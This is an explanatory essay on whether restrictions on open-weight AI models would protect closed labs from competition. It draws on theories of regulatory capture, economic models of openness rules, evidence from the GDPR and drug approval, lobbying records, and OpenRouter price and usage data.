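An otherwise admiring article in ProMarket points out that Stigler claimed too much. His own figures show that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, which is what a government that cared about its roads would do. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has since offered a milder version of Stigler's argument, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still burden small firms more than large ones.

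### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators economics, but many of them already knew it. To his surprise, some industry representatives feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the bars competed with them. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer.

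In the dispute over open weights, Hinton and Bengio would be the Baptists and the closed labs the bootleggers. The theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are insincere or wrong about the dangers of alcohol. It is more useful as a warning about the details of regulation, because a company's lawyers will consider who can afford a required test, while a scientist who wants dangerous models tested may not think much about it.

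The comparison fails in one important way, because bootleggers sell the alcohol that Baptists want to stop people drinking, so a Sunday closing law partly defeats its own purpose. If a rule against open weights sent customers to a closed lab, they would get a monitored model that refuses dangerous requests, which is roughly what Hinton wants. The public might then be safer, even though the lab would also get richer.

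Supporters of openness include a similar pair in university researchers, who need open models for their work, and Nvidia, which sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It explains why odd coalitions form, but not how a given rule would affect each company.

### Raising rivals' costs

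A dominant company can drive out competitors by cutting its prices, but it loses money while it does so. Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that increasing competitors' costs is often a better strategy, because it is profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

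A rule usually raises everyone's costs to some extent. The dominant company still gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. If it keeps its output the same, their formula for the price rise amounts to this:

*Price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + E ÷ (s × R))*

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer. E measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, s is the rivals' share of the market, and R measures how readily rivals expand when the price rises.

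Suppose a leading lab has 60 per cent of a market and its rivals have 40, with E at 1 and R at 2. A rule that adds $9 a month to the rivals' cost of serving each customer raises the price by $4. The lab gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost. If customers were much quicker to leave, with E at 10, the price would rise by only 67 cents, and the lab would have little reason to want the rule.

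This formula fits open weights poorly. When a hosting company runs Kimi for its customers, the cost of answering one more request is mostly computing. An audit of Moonshot doesn't change that cost, so it doesn't raise the price of using a model Moonshot has already published. The audit is a fixed cost, which stays the same however much people use the model. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with sales.

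Fixed costs matter more to a company deciding whether to enter a market than to one already in it. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, observe in a footnote that a potential entrant looks at its average cost, which includes fixed costs. An expensive rule would therefore reduce competition mainly by preventing some new open models from being developed, and would have little effect on the ones people already have.

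Salop and colleagues also suggest a way to test the charge of self-interest. If a rule couldn't plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring the favoured firms extra profit, we can reject the idea that those firms wanted it for that reason. This applies to a duty on the largest closed labs to guard their weights. But a rule that does raise rivals' costs may also protect the public, so the higher costs don't prove that the firms supported it out of self-interest.

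### A $10 million rule

Suppose a law requires tests, documents and an outside audit that cost every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. Legislators then consider exempting developers with annual revenue below $500 million, the threshold California uses for most of its requirements.

| Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20 per cent | Nothing |
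| $499 million | 2 per cent | Nothing |
| $501 million | 2 per cent | $10 million |
| $2 billion | 0.5 per cent | $10 million |
| $20 billion | 0.05 per cent | $10 million |

Without the exemption, the law would cost the smallest company a fifth of its revenue and the largest a two-thousandth. A start-up that had to pay this might never launch. The exemption removes this problem completely, so anyone who says a law with such a threshold will crush start-ups should explain how.

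The burden now falls most heavily on companies just above the threshold. A company with $499 million in revenue that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit needs another $50 million in sales to recover the $10 million. It might prefer to stay below the threshold, which would benefit the company with $20 billion. But a lab that doubles its revenue every year would add that $50 million in about seven weeks, so the threshold would mostly discourage companies that were already growing slowly. Legislators can also make the threshold less abrupt by adding duties in stages, as the FRONTIER Act does.

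Exemptions like this are common. Stigler's explanation was that small firms have more influence in politics than their sales would give them in the market. The oil quotas, for example, let the smallest refineries import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Regulation can thus protect an industry from outsiders while favouring its smaller members.

Revenue is also a misleading measure for developers who give their models away. A company may spend $1 billion on a model and earn $50 million from it. The $10 million would be 20 per cent of its revenue but only 1 per cent of its spending, and investors who had already paid for the model would presumably provide whatever revenue did not cover.

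Another reply to the capture argument is that training a frontier model costs so much more than complying with the rules that compliance can't be the main barrier to entry. SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a $10 million compliance bill would have been less than a tenth of the training cost. This reply is strong for today's audits and paperwork, but it weakens if training becomes cheaper while audit prices stay the same, or if someone produces a dangerous model by fine-tuning a free one.

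The reply also leaves out the cost of uncertainty. If there is a one-in-four chance that a regulator will refuse a licence after a developer has spent $100 million on training, the expected loss is $25 million, more than twice the compliance cost in the example. The chance of refusal would probably be higher for open releases, so a licensing system could discourage investment in open models even if its fees were tiny.

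### Duties that money can't meet

Suppose the law instead required developers to be able to withdraw a model from every user. This would cost Anthropic almost nothing, but Moonshot couldn't withdraw published weights even if it spent $10 billion, so the requirement would effectively ban open releases. The product standard that Salop and Scheffman describe has the same effect when only the dominant company's product can meet it.

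The duty bans only one way of releasing models, though, so Moonshot could comply by selling Kimi only through its API. The number of developers might then stay the same, but buyers would lose the competition between companies that host the same model. If five hosts offered an open model for $1 per million tokens and the developer then closed the next version, the developer could charge up to the price at which customers would switch to something else.

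A size threshold protects open developers less from a duty they can't perform at any size than from an audit fee, which they can pay once they have grown past the threshold.

A ban of this kind can become law without anyone lobbying for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise ask people who have it, and that dominant technology companies supply much of it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that regulatory capture need not be corrupt. An official who learns about AI safety from a closed lab's engineers will hear a lot about monitoring accounts and cutting off customers, because that is what the engineers do. The official might then require these measures of everyone without considering open weights.

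Legislators could reduce this risk by specifying the result they want and letting developers choose the method. An open developer can't monitor users for questions about pathogens, but it can try to make a model that wouldn't help with them. For very capable models, even that may be impossible. The rule would then block open release because of the danger, which is easier to defend than blocking it because the law requires a method that open developers can't use.

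Restrictions can also benefit established firms that are not AI labs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will threaten lawyers, schools, health care, finance and the media, all of which could try to influence a central AI regulator. If lawyers persuaded the regulator to keep AI out of legal advice, established law firms would gain at the expense of both OpenAI and Moonshot.

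### Why do incumbents fight regulation?

Large companies often oppose safety rules, which is odd if those rules protect them. OpenAI, for example, opposed SB 1047. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture. It added that even some challengers were asking governments to intervene.

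Stigler answers that burdensome rules are exceptions and that his theory explains them too. But if a company's support for a rule and its opposition both fit the theory, neither is much evidence for it. A company's position is easier to interpret if we know what alternative it expected. A lab that opposes a strict state law may be hoping for a mild national one, or for no law. Its opposition then shows that the strict law would burden it, but not whether the law would burden its rivals more.

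Researchers who study industry influence on AI policy mostly worry about weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might achieve it. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Ng's fear of heavy rules against open models could fit only the last of these.

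The interviews also covered the ways in which companies exert influence:

| Channel of influence | Experts who identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers measure how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often it changes a law. The most common answer applies to both camps. Without saying anything false, a closed lab can draw attention to the dangers of open weights by keeping officials talking about pathogens, and an open developer can draw attention away from them by keeping officials talking about China. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for research, which would make officials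 less dependent on either camp.

A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. The researchers looked for signs of corporate influence in news coverage of large international AI events. They identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares them to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The most common justifications they found included the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. Because they searched for influence, they can't say how often companies tried and failed to gain it. But their findings look more like an industry escaping rules than one designing rules to hold back its rivals.

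### A model of compulsory openness

Two groups of economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of openness and regulation. Both groups study rules that encourage openness, so neither directly tests whether restrictions protect incumbents. But their models show how developers might change their prices or what they publish in response to a rule.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which they revised in November 2026, imagine an established developer, a new developer and a company that builds an application, such as a legal assistant. The game has two periods:

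1. The established developer charges the builder a high or a low fee and decides how open to make its model.
2. The builder decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which people use more.
3. The new developer arrives with a rival model at the low fee.
4. The builder stays or switches, and adapts whichever model it has chosen.

Openness makes the established developer's model cheaper to adapt, but what the developer publishes also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later. Experience works the other way, because a builder that has used a model for a while knows its quirks and can adapt the next version more cheaply. In the second period both developers are fully open and charge the low fee, so the builder stays if

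*k × Q ≥ η*

where Q is the builder's effort in the first period, η is the established developer's openness in that period, and k is how much the experience helps. The left side is the advantage of staying, and the right side is the advantage that the developer has handed to its rival.

Xu and colleagues find that the developer's best strategy depends on k. When experience helps little, the developer charges the high fee, opens its model fully and lets the builder leave (Harvest). When experience helps more, it keeps the high fee but limits openness so that the builder stays (Defend). When experience helps a lot, it charges the low fee so that the builder uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay, even though the model is fairly open (Dominate).

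If a law requires full openness, a developer that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the builder, so it has no reason to charge the low fee. The table uses values from one of the paper's illustrations, with k at 0.26. The developer charges the fee per unit of use. Each unit earns the builder 5, and full openness is 1.5.

| | Developer chooses freely | Law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|
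| Fee in the first period | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Openness in the first period | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Builder's effort in the first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Model used in the second period | The established developer's | The newcomer's |
| Builder's effort in the second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |

The model becomes slightly more open, but the builder does much less with it because the fee has risen fivefold. Total welfare, meaning all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users, falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, a net loss of 4.6, or about 3 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

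With these values, the trap occurs only in a narrow range of k. The model covers k from 0 to about 0.267. Below 0.192 the law changes nothing, because the developer would have been fully open anyway. The law raises welfare between 0.192 and 0.257 and lowers it only above 0.257, in the top 4 per cent of the range. Nobody has measured k for real companies, so we can't infer from these figures how common the trap would be.

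The result also assumes that the two models are equally capable, that the newcomer always enters and always charges the low fee, and that the builder considers only current profit when it decides how much to adapt. The most important assumption is that the builder's experience is useless with the rival's model. Xu and colleagues show that the trap can disappear if some of the experience carries over, or if published material does less to help rivals. If entering the market is costly, a duty to be open can raise welfare by letting in a newcomer that would otherwise have stayed away. Their analysis does not consider safety.

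Their equations can also model a release limit. Suppose a rule caps the newcomer's openness at 0.5 but leaves the established developer's at 1.5, because that developer relies on a good API and support tools that the rule doesn't cover. The newcomer's model then costs two-thirds more to adapt. Even if experience doesn't help, the established developer can now keep the builder by cutting its own early openness to about 0.67. Its profit rises by about 3 per cent, and the builder's effort in the second period falls by 60 per cent. This is the mechanism that Ng and LeCun fear. It works because the rule affects one developer more than the other. A cap that reduced both developers' openness equally in the second period would not give the established one this advantage.

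### A model of exemptions for open developers

Some laws reward openness instead of requiring it. The EU, for instance, exempts models with free licences from some documentation duties. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) examine when such a reward would persuade a developer to open its model.

Their game has a regulator, a developer with a general model, and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what penalty a developer pays if its model falls short. The penalty can be the cost of complying with rules that open models are exempt from. The developer and the specialist then agree how to divide the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides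 how much to improve it.

Opening the model reduces the developer's direct revenue and adds the cost of documenting and releasing it safely. In return, the developer gains some reputation and saves on hosting, because users run the model themselves. The developer is indifferent between opening and staying closed when

*penalty = θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁*

Here θ is the required openness, α₀ is the original model's performance, and α₁ is the finished product's performance, which is also its revenue in this economic model. δ is the developer's share of revenue, ε is the reputational benefit, and c is the saving on hosting. The term α₀/α₁ comes from the cost of release.

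Suppose the finished product earns $100 million, the required openness is 0.6 and the developer's share is half. Suppose also that reputation is worth 15 per cent of revenue, hosting costs 1 per cent, and the specialist has improved the model only slightly, so α₀/α₁ is close to 1. The developer would then prefer to open the model only if the penalty reached about $80 million. An exemption that saved it $10 million, as in the earlier example, would be far too small.

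About three-quarters of the $80 million comes from the assumed cost of release, which Qiu and colleagues set in proportion to the model's performance. That might be reasonable for a very capable model, since careful testing of altered copies is expensive. But if releasing the weights cost nothing, the required penalty would fall to about $20 million. Anyone who uses the result to argue that exemptions are pointless should first check the assumed release cost.

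Qiu and colleagues find that a well-chosen openness rule can benefit both a model's developer and the specialist company that adapts it when the original model is weak, because the specialist improves it so much that there is more revenue to share. When the model is strong, the rule can shift money from the developer to the specialist. If the regulator demands too much openness relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, or withdraws the model, and nobody gains.

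Qiu and colleagues' game includes no rival developer, and they name competition between developers as a subject for later work. A developer would have less to lose by opening its model if another company's free model had already cut into its sales. The game also leaves out the risk of misuse.

Even so, the formula poses a problem for governments that want more openness, because the required penalty grows with revenue. A developer that earned $10 billion on the same terms would keep its model closed unless the penalty exceeded about $8 billion. A flat penalty of $90 million would persuade the company with $100 million in revenue to publish its weights, while the market leader would pay and keep its model closed. A rule meant to promote open AI could then leave the largest closed developer as the only one able to afford to stay closed. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest scaling penalties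 to characteristics such as a model's performance.

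## What have comparable rules done to competition?

No AI licensing system has run long enough for anyone to measure whether it protects incumbents. Economists have studied how other rules affected competition, though, and one of the closest cases is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It applies to organisations anywhere in the world that handle the personal data of people in the EU. They need a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The EU passed the law in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018.

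Like many proposed AI rules, the GDPR covers fast-changing software, and it left companies unsure what would count as compliance. But it has no revenue threshold like the one that spares start-ups from most duties under California's AI law.

Economists usually measure a law's effect by comparing a group it covers with one it doesn't. Suppose start-up deals in Europe fall from 100 a month to 90 after a law takes effect, while deals in the United States rise from 100 to 105. The estimated effect is a loss of 15 deals a month, because without the law Europe would presumably have gained five as well. An unaffected group is often hard to find for the GDPR. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) explains that foreign companies with European customers have to comply too, and that some changed their practices worldwide.

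### Websites and their suppliers

Websites use outside companies to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which of these suppliers 27,303 popular sites used, from two days before the May 2018 deadline for complying with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, until that December. They connected as if from France so that the sites would treat them as visitors protected by the law.

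Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, mostly keeping the biggest ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time.

The study measures concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage market share and adding the results. Ten suppliers with 10 per cent each would score 1,000, and a monopoly would score 10,000.

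| Type of supplier | Before | One week after | Change after one week | Change by end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Visitor measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The 17 per cent rise was less serious than it sounds, because the concentration score stayed below 2,500, the level above which American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated. The rise in visitor measurement was smaller in percentage terms but is more worrying. Google Analytics already dominated that market, and the market's score rose by 239 points, while regulators look closely at mergers that add 100. Google and Facebook account for all of the overall increase in concentration. Among the other suppliers, concentration fell by 6 per cent.

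Concentration rose about as much on sites without a consent pop-up as on sites with one, so the increase probably came from the sites' choices rather than their visitors'. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a site may favour a large supplier because it offers a better product or seems less legally risky.

By December most of the effect had gone, except in advertising. Sites may have relaxed their compliance because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. But their use of suppliers had been growing before the law, so the total might have recovered even if the law was still reducing it. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations without a comparison group, and they gave the most weight to the first week's results.

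*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) did use a comparison group. It followed 294 publishers for 32 months and found that tracking software increased both on sites covered by the law and on the others. The covered sites ended up with about four fewer trackers each than they would have had without the law, a reduction of 14.79 per cent. The law therefore seems to have brought a lasting gain in privacy, which the simple before-and-after comparison had hidden. That comparison could also have hidden a lasting effect on market concentration.

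Small websites also seem to have lost more visitors than large ones. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 sites and finds that weekly visits were down 4.88 per cent after three months and 10.02 per cent after eighteen. The smallest sites had some of the largest declines, though nearly a quarter of all sites gained visits. The losses grew as regulators enforced the law, so a study that ends in 2018 may miss some of the harm to small firms.

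### A third of the apps on Google Play

The most dramatic claim about the GDPR is that it drove out about a third of the available apps on Google Play, the main shop for Android phones, and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2 per cent. It comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect.

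They also found that the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, so the law didn't only discourage apps that nobody would have used. Using an economic model, they estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps. The estimate doesn't count any benefit from better privacy.

A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of these apps itself. Google had announced a clean-up of outdated apps in December 2017, and the number on Google Play fell by more than 116,000 in a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, where European users spend a lot of money, had no similar drop.

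Janßen and colleagues thought the timing ruled out Google's policies as an explanation, but the Oxford researchers say they missed the clean-up. One comparison in the Janßen paper also fits the Oxford explanation. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 per cent of those from Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Janßen and colleagues treat this as a sign that the law affected the whole world, but the figures would look much the same if Google was deleting old apps everywhere.

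Apps that asked for sensitive data were nearly twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that didn't. The privacy law may explain the difference, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so this evidence is inconclusive too.

The evidence that the GDPR reduced the number of new apps is stronger. New apps also fell by about half on Apple's App Store, which Google's clean-up can't easily explain. The decline began before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, perhaps because developers saw the law coming or because the market for apps was filling up. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had given up completely. Even so, its results suggest that the GDPR substantially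 reduced the number of new apps but probably didn't remove a third of all apps by itself.

### Investment in start-ups

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman have compared investment in European and American technology start-ups several times, with more data each time. The first version, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), covered only about four months after the law took effect. It found that, relative to the United States, the EU had 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week and 39.6 per cent less money in the average deal. Companies less than three years old seemed to suffer most.

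*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), which uses data from 2014 to 2019, reports that the monthly number of deals in the EU fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States, and by a similar amount relative to other countries. The effects were largest in the first six months, but some lasted into 2019. First investments in new companies fell by 17.8 per cent.

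The latest version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separates investors by where they are based. It finds that American investors led 20.63 per cent fewer EU deals, while European investors led 12.98 per cent fewer, a fall that was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor, which offset part of the loss. This suggests that uncertainty about an unfamiliar law, which European investors could judge better, partly deterred American investors. Data Catalyst, a technology policy group, supported two of the four economists.

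These are among the most careful estimates for the GDPR, but they may overstate the total loss of investment. If an American investor turns down a start-up in Berlin and backs one in Boston instead, Europe loses a deal and the comparison group gains one, so the measured gap grows by two deals even though the worldwide total is unchanged. An AI rule in one country could similarly move investment in open models to another country without reducing it much overall, but investors could not avoid a rule that applied everywhere by moving their money.

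### What the GDPR can predict about AI rules

Johnson reviewed the research and concluded that most studies found harm to firms and that the evidence on innovation is mixed. Small firms generally suffered more, even though regulators imposed the seven largest fines up to September 2022 on Amazon, Meta and Google. A regulator can therefore focus on the biggest companies and still leave their smaller rivals worse off.

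The results for small firms are a poor guide to the likely effects of a law like California's SB 53, which exempts such firms from most of its duties, but a better guide to those of a licence that every developer would need.

The websites' behaviour is relevant even where a law exempts companies below a threshold. If a hospital could be fined for using an unsafe AI model, its lawyers might tell it to buy from OpenAI, which can offer a contract and a compliance department, instead of using an open model from a small, exempt company. The exemption would save the small company the cost of an audit, but it would still lose the customer. Legislators could reduce this effect by telling hospitals which precautions are enough for a model of any size.

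The GDPR is less informative about duties that open developers can't perform no matter how much they spend, such as recalling published weights, because even a small advertising company could obtain the required consent if it spent enough on lawyers and software.

### What drug approval bought and cost

The GDPR lets a company launch a product without permission, so it isn't evidence of what an approval system does. Medicine approval is a better comparison, and Bengio's proposed AI agency is modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

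Since 1938 American companies have had to show the FDA that a new drug is safe. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she wanted better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but in very few Americans. Nobody had proved the danger when Kelsey first refused, so a rule that allowed delay only after proof of harm would have let the drug through.

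In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs then fell from roughly 40 a year to about 16. He didn't find that the lost drugs were mainly useless, and he concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. However, the productivity of drug research also fell in Britain, though by less, and Britain hadn't passed the same law. The law was therefore probably responsible for only part of the American decline.

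Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) found that tighter FDA rules badly damaged research at small drug companies. The largest companies were much less affected and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. Ng and LeCun expect a similar result from AI licensing. The FDA system that produced this result also prevented a disaster.

Later evidence suggests that some of the harm from drug regulation came from slow reviews. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. An AI regulator with enough staff might similarly delay open models much less than a poorly funded one, without lowering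 its standards.

Approval is harder on open models than on drugs for two reasons. A company that pays for drug trials can usually recover the money, because a patent stops others from selling the drug for years. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets others host the model and compete with the developer, so it has no comparable way to recover the cost of approval. Delay also matters more in AI, because a drug can sell for a decade or longer, while an open model held up for six months by approval may come out after a better one.

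The safety benefit may be smaller too. The FDA could keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies while it was on sale in Germany. An American AI agency that refused to approve an open model couldn't stop an attacker from downloading a similar one published abroad.

### Forecasts of what AI rules cost

The estimates for AI rules are mostly forecasts, and the best-known ones don't cover frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. Large companies often have one already, so this cost would fall mainly on newcomers.

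The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost a fifth. Andrea Renda, who led the study, objected that the think tank had applied the costs far too widely. Most AI systems would not count as high-risk, and many companies already did some of what the Act required.

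Neither side estimated what it would cost Meta or Moonshot to publish a model, because the EU added its rules for general-purpose models later. The $10 million compliance bill in the earlier example was also an assumption. Invoices from auditors and outside testers would be more useful than another forecast, and governments could collect them from the developers that the new laws already cover.

### Lobbying and campaign money

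Lobbying records show how much companies spend but not which policies they support. Meta, then the leading publisher of American open models, reported spending about $24 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, about ten times as much as the closed labs OpenAI ($1.76 million) and Anthropic ($720,000) combined. But Meta was also lobbying on privacy, children's safety and other subjects, and American disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. OpenAI would be hard to classify even with better forms, because it has both warned about open models and signed a letter supporting them.

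Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in open-source companies, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, a closed lab. In February 2026 Anthropic, another closed lab, gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. The donors disagreed mainly about how much regulation there should be, so their spending is poor evidence of a joint campaign by closed labs against open ones.

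### Releases that developers withheld

Anyone claiming that a rule stopped an open release needs an example of a developer that would have published its model if the rule hadn't existed. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 isn't an example, because the company chose to wait. Neither is Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed, because Meta had a commercial reason to sell access.

When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence barred people living in the EU, and companies based mainly there, from using the versions that could interpret images. The text-only versions had no such restriction. A start-up in Zurich could therefore build on the image-reading versions when one in Munich could not. People in the EU could still use products that others had built with them.

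Meta had blamed an unpredictable European regulatory environment. According to Axios that July, its problem was with the GDPR, particularly over training on Europeans' data, not with the AI Act. This is Meta's own explanation, and the company was campaigning for looser European rules at the time, so it had a reason to make the consequences visible. But the restriction was real, and Meta lost some of the European developers it wanted to attract because of it.

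Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has also excluded the EU from its licences for several of its open Hunyuan models. The licences give no reason for the exclusion, so regulation is a plausible but not established explanation. Both companies released their weights online, so their licences could deter a European company with lawyers but would do little to stop a criminal who downloaded the files.

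## Do open models limit the market power of closed labs?

Restrictions on open models can protect closed labs from competition only if the two compete. If Anthropic could sell as much access to Claude at the same price whether or not anyone could download GLM-5.3, a rule that kept GLM-5.3 off the market would do little for Anthropic's profits. In 2025 open models did surprisingly little to limit closed labs' market power, which is their ability to charge well above their costs without losing many customers. In 2026 open models took over a lot of cheap, routine work, but the closed labs' revenue kept growing fast.

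### How public weights push prices down

A lab that keeps its weights private decides who may sell the model, so customers have to buy from the lab or its cloud partners. Once a developer publishes the weights, any company with suitable machines can sell access to the same model, unless the licence forbids it. Groq, Cerebras and Together AI do this with models that other companies trained.

Suppose the computing for a million tokens costs a host 20 cents. If one host charges $1, another can win its customers by charging 80 cents, and a third by charging 50. The price stops falling a little above 20 cents. It doesn't have to cover the cost of training, because the developer has already paid for that.

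Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, looked for this effect on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers and companies send requests to hundreds of models. From May to September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones 23 cents, according to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* That makes closed models about eight times as expensive. Nagle and Yue report six times, presumably because they average the prices differently.

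Economists often measure market power as the share of the price that is above the cost of serving one more customer. If a closed model also cost 23 cents to run, that share would be 88 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, since some closed models need more computing for each answer. Labs also pay for training out of the difference between price and running cost, so a high share doesn't mean high profits.

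### Savings that customers passed up

Despite their higher prices, closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and took more than 95 per cent of the revenue. Better quality explains only part of this lead. Open models averaged about 90 per cent of closed models' performance on benchmarks, and they usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, compared with 27 weeks a year earlier.

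Nagle and Yue looked for customers who were using a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. They calculated what those customers would have saved by switching. On OpenRouter this came to between $104 million and $146 million for 2025, or 57 to 80 per cent of all spending there. Scaling this up to a market of about $35 billion gave a saving of $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market's size and the amount of switching gave savings from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

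They also did the calculation in reverse, moving existing users of open models to closed ones. By this estimate, open models were already worth between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year to their users, a small fraction of their potential value.

The $24.8 billion is best read as a measure of how reluctant customers were to switch. It leaves out the cost of switching, which can be large for a company that has spent a year building its software around Claude. It also assumes that benchmarks capture everything customers care about, such as reliability or a contract that satisfies their lawyers. And it extends to the whole market a pattern from a marketplace with just under 1 per cent of it. Nagle points out that OpenRouter attracts people who want to swap models, so customers elsewhere may be even more loyal to closed ones. (He is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes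 open-source software.)

If most customers will pay six times as much to stay with a closed lab, whatever the reason for their loyalty, open models pose little threat to the lab, and a rule against them would bring it little extra business. On the 2025 evidence, Ng and LeCun may have overestimated what the labs stood to gain from restrictions, even if they were right about the labs' motives.

### OpenRouter's figures for 2026

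That evidence soon became outdated. The shares in this table all come from OpenRouter, but they cover different customers and models, so they don't form a single trend.

| Period | Whose use | Which models | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | Everyone's | Closed | About 80 per cent |
| January 2026 | Everyone's | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | 55 per cent |
| June 2026 | Everyone's | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | 33 per cent |
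| February to mid-2026 | US businesses' | Chinese | At least 30 per cent every week, with a peak of 46 per cent |
| July 2026 | US companies' | Chinese | About 60 per cent |
| August 2026 | Requests from the US | Open-weight, mostly Chinese | 60 per cent |

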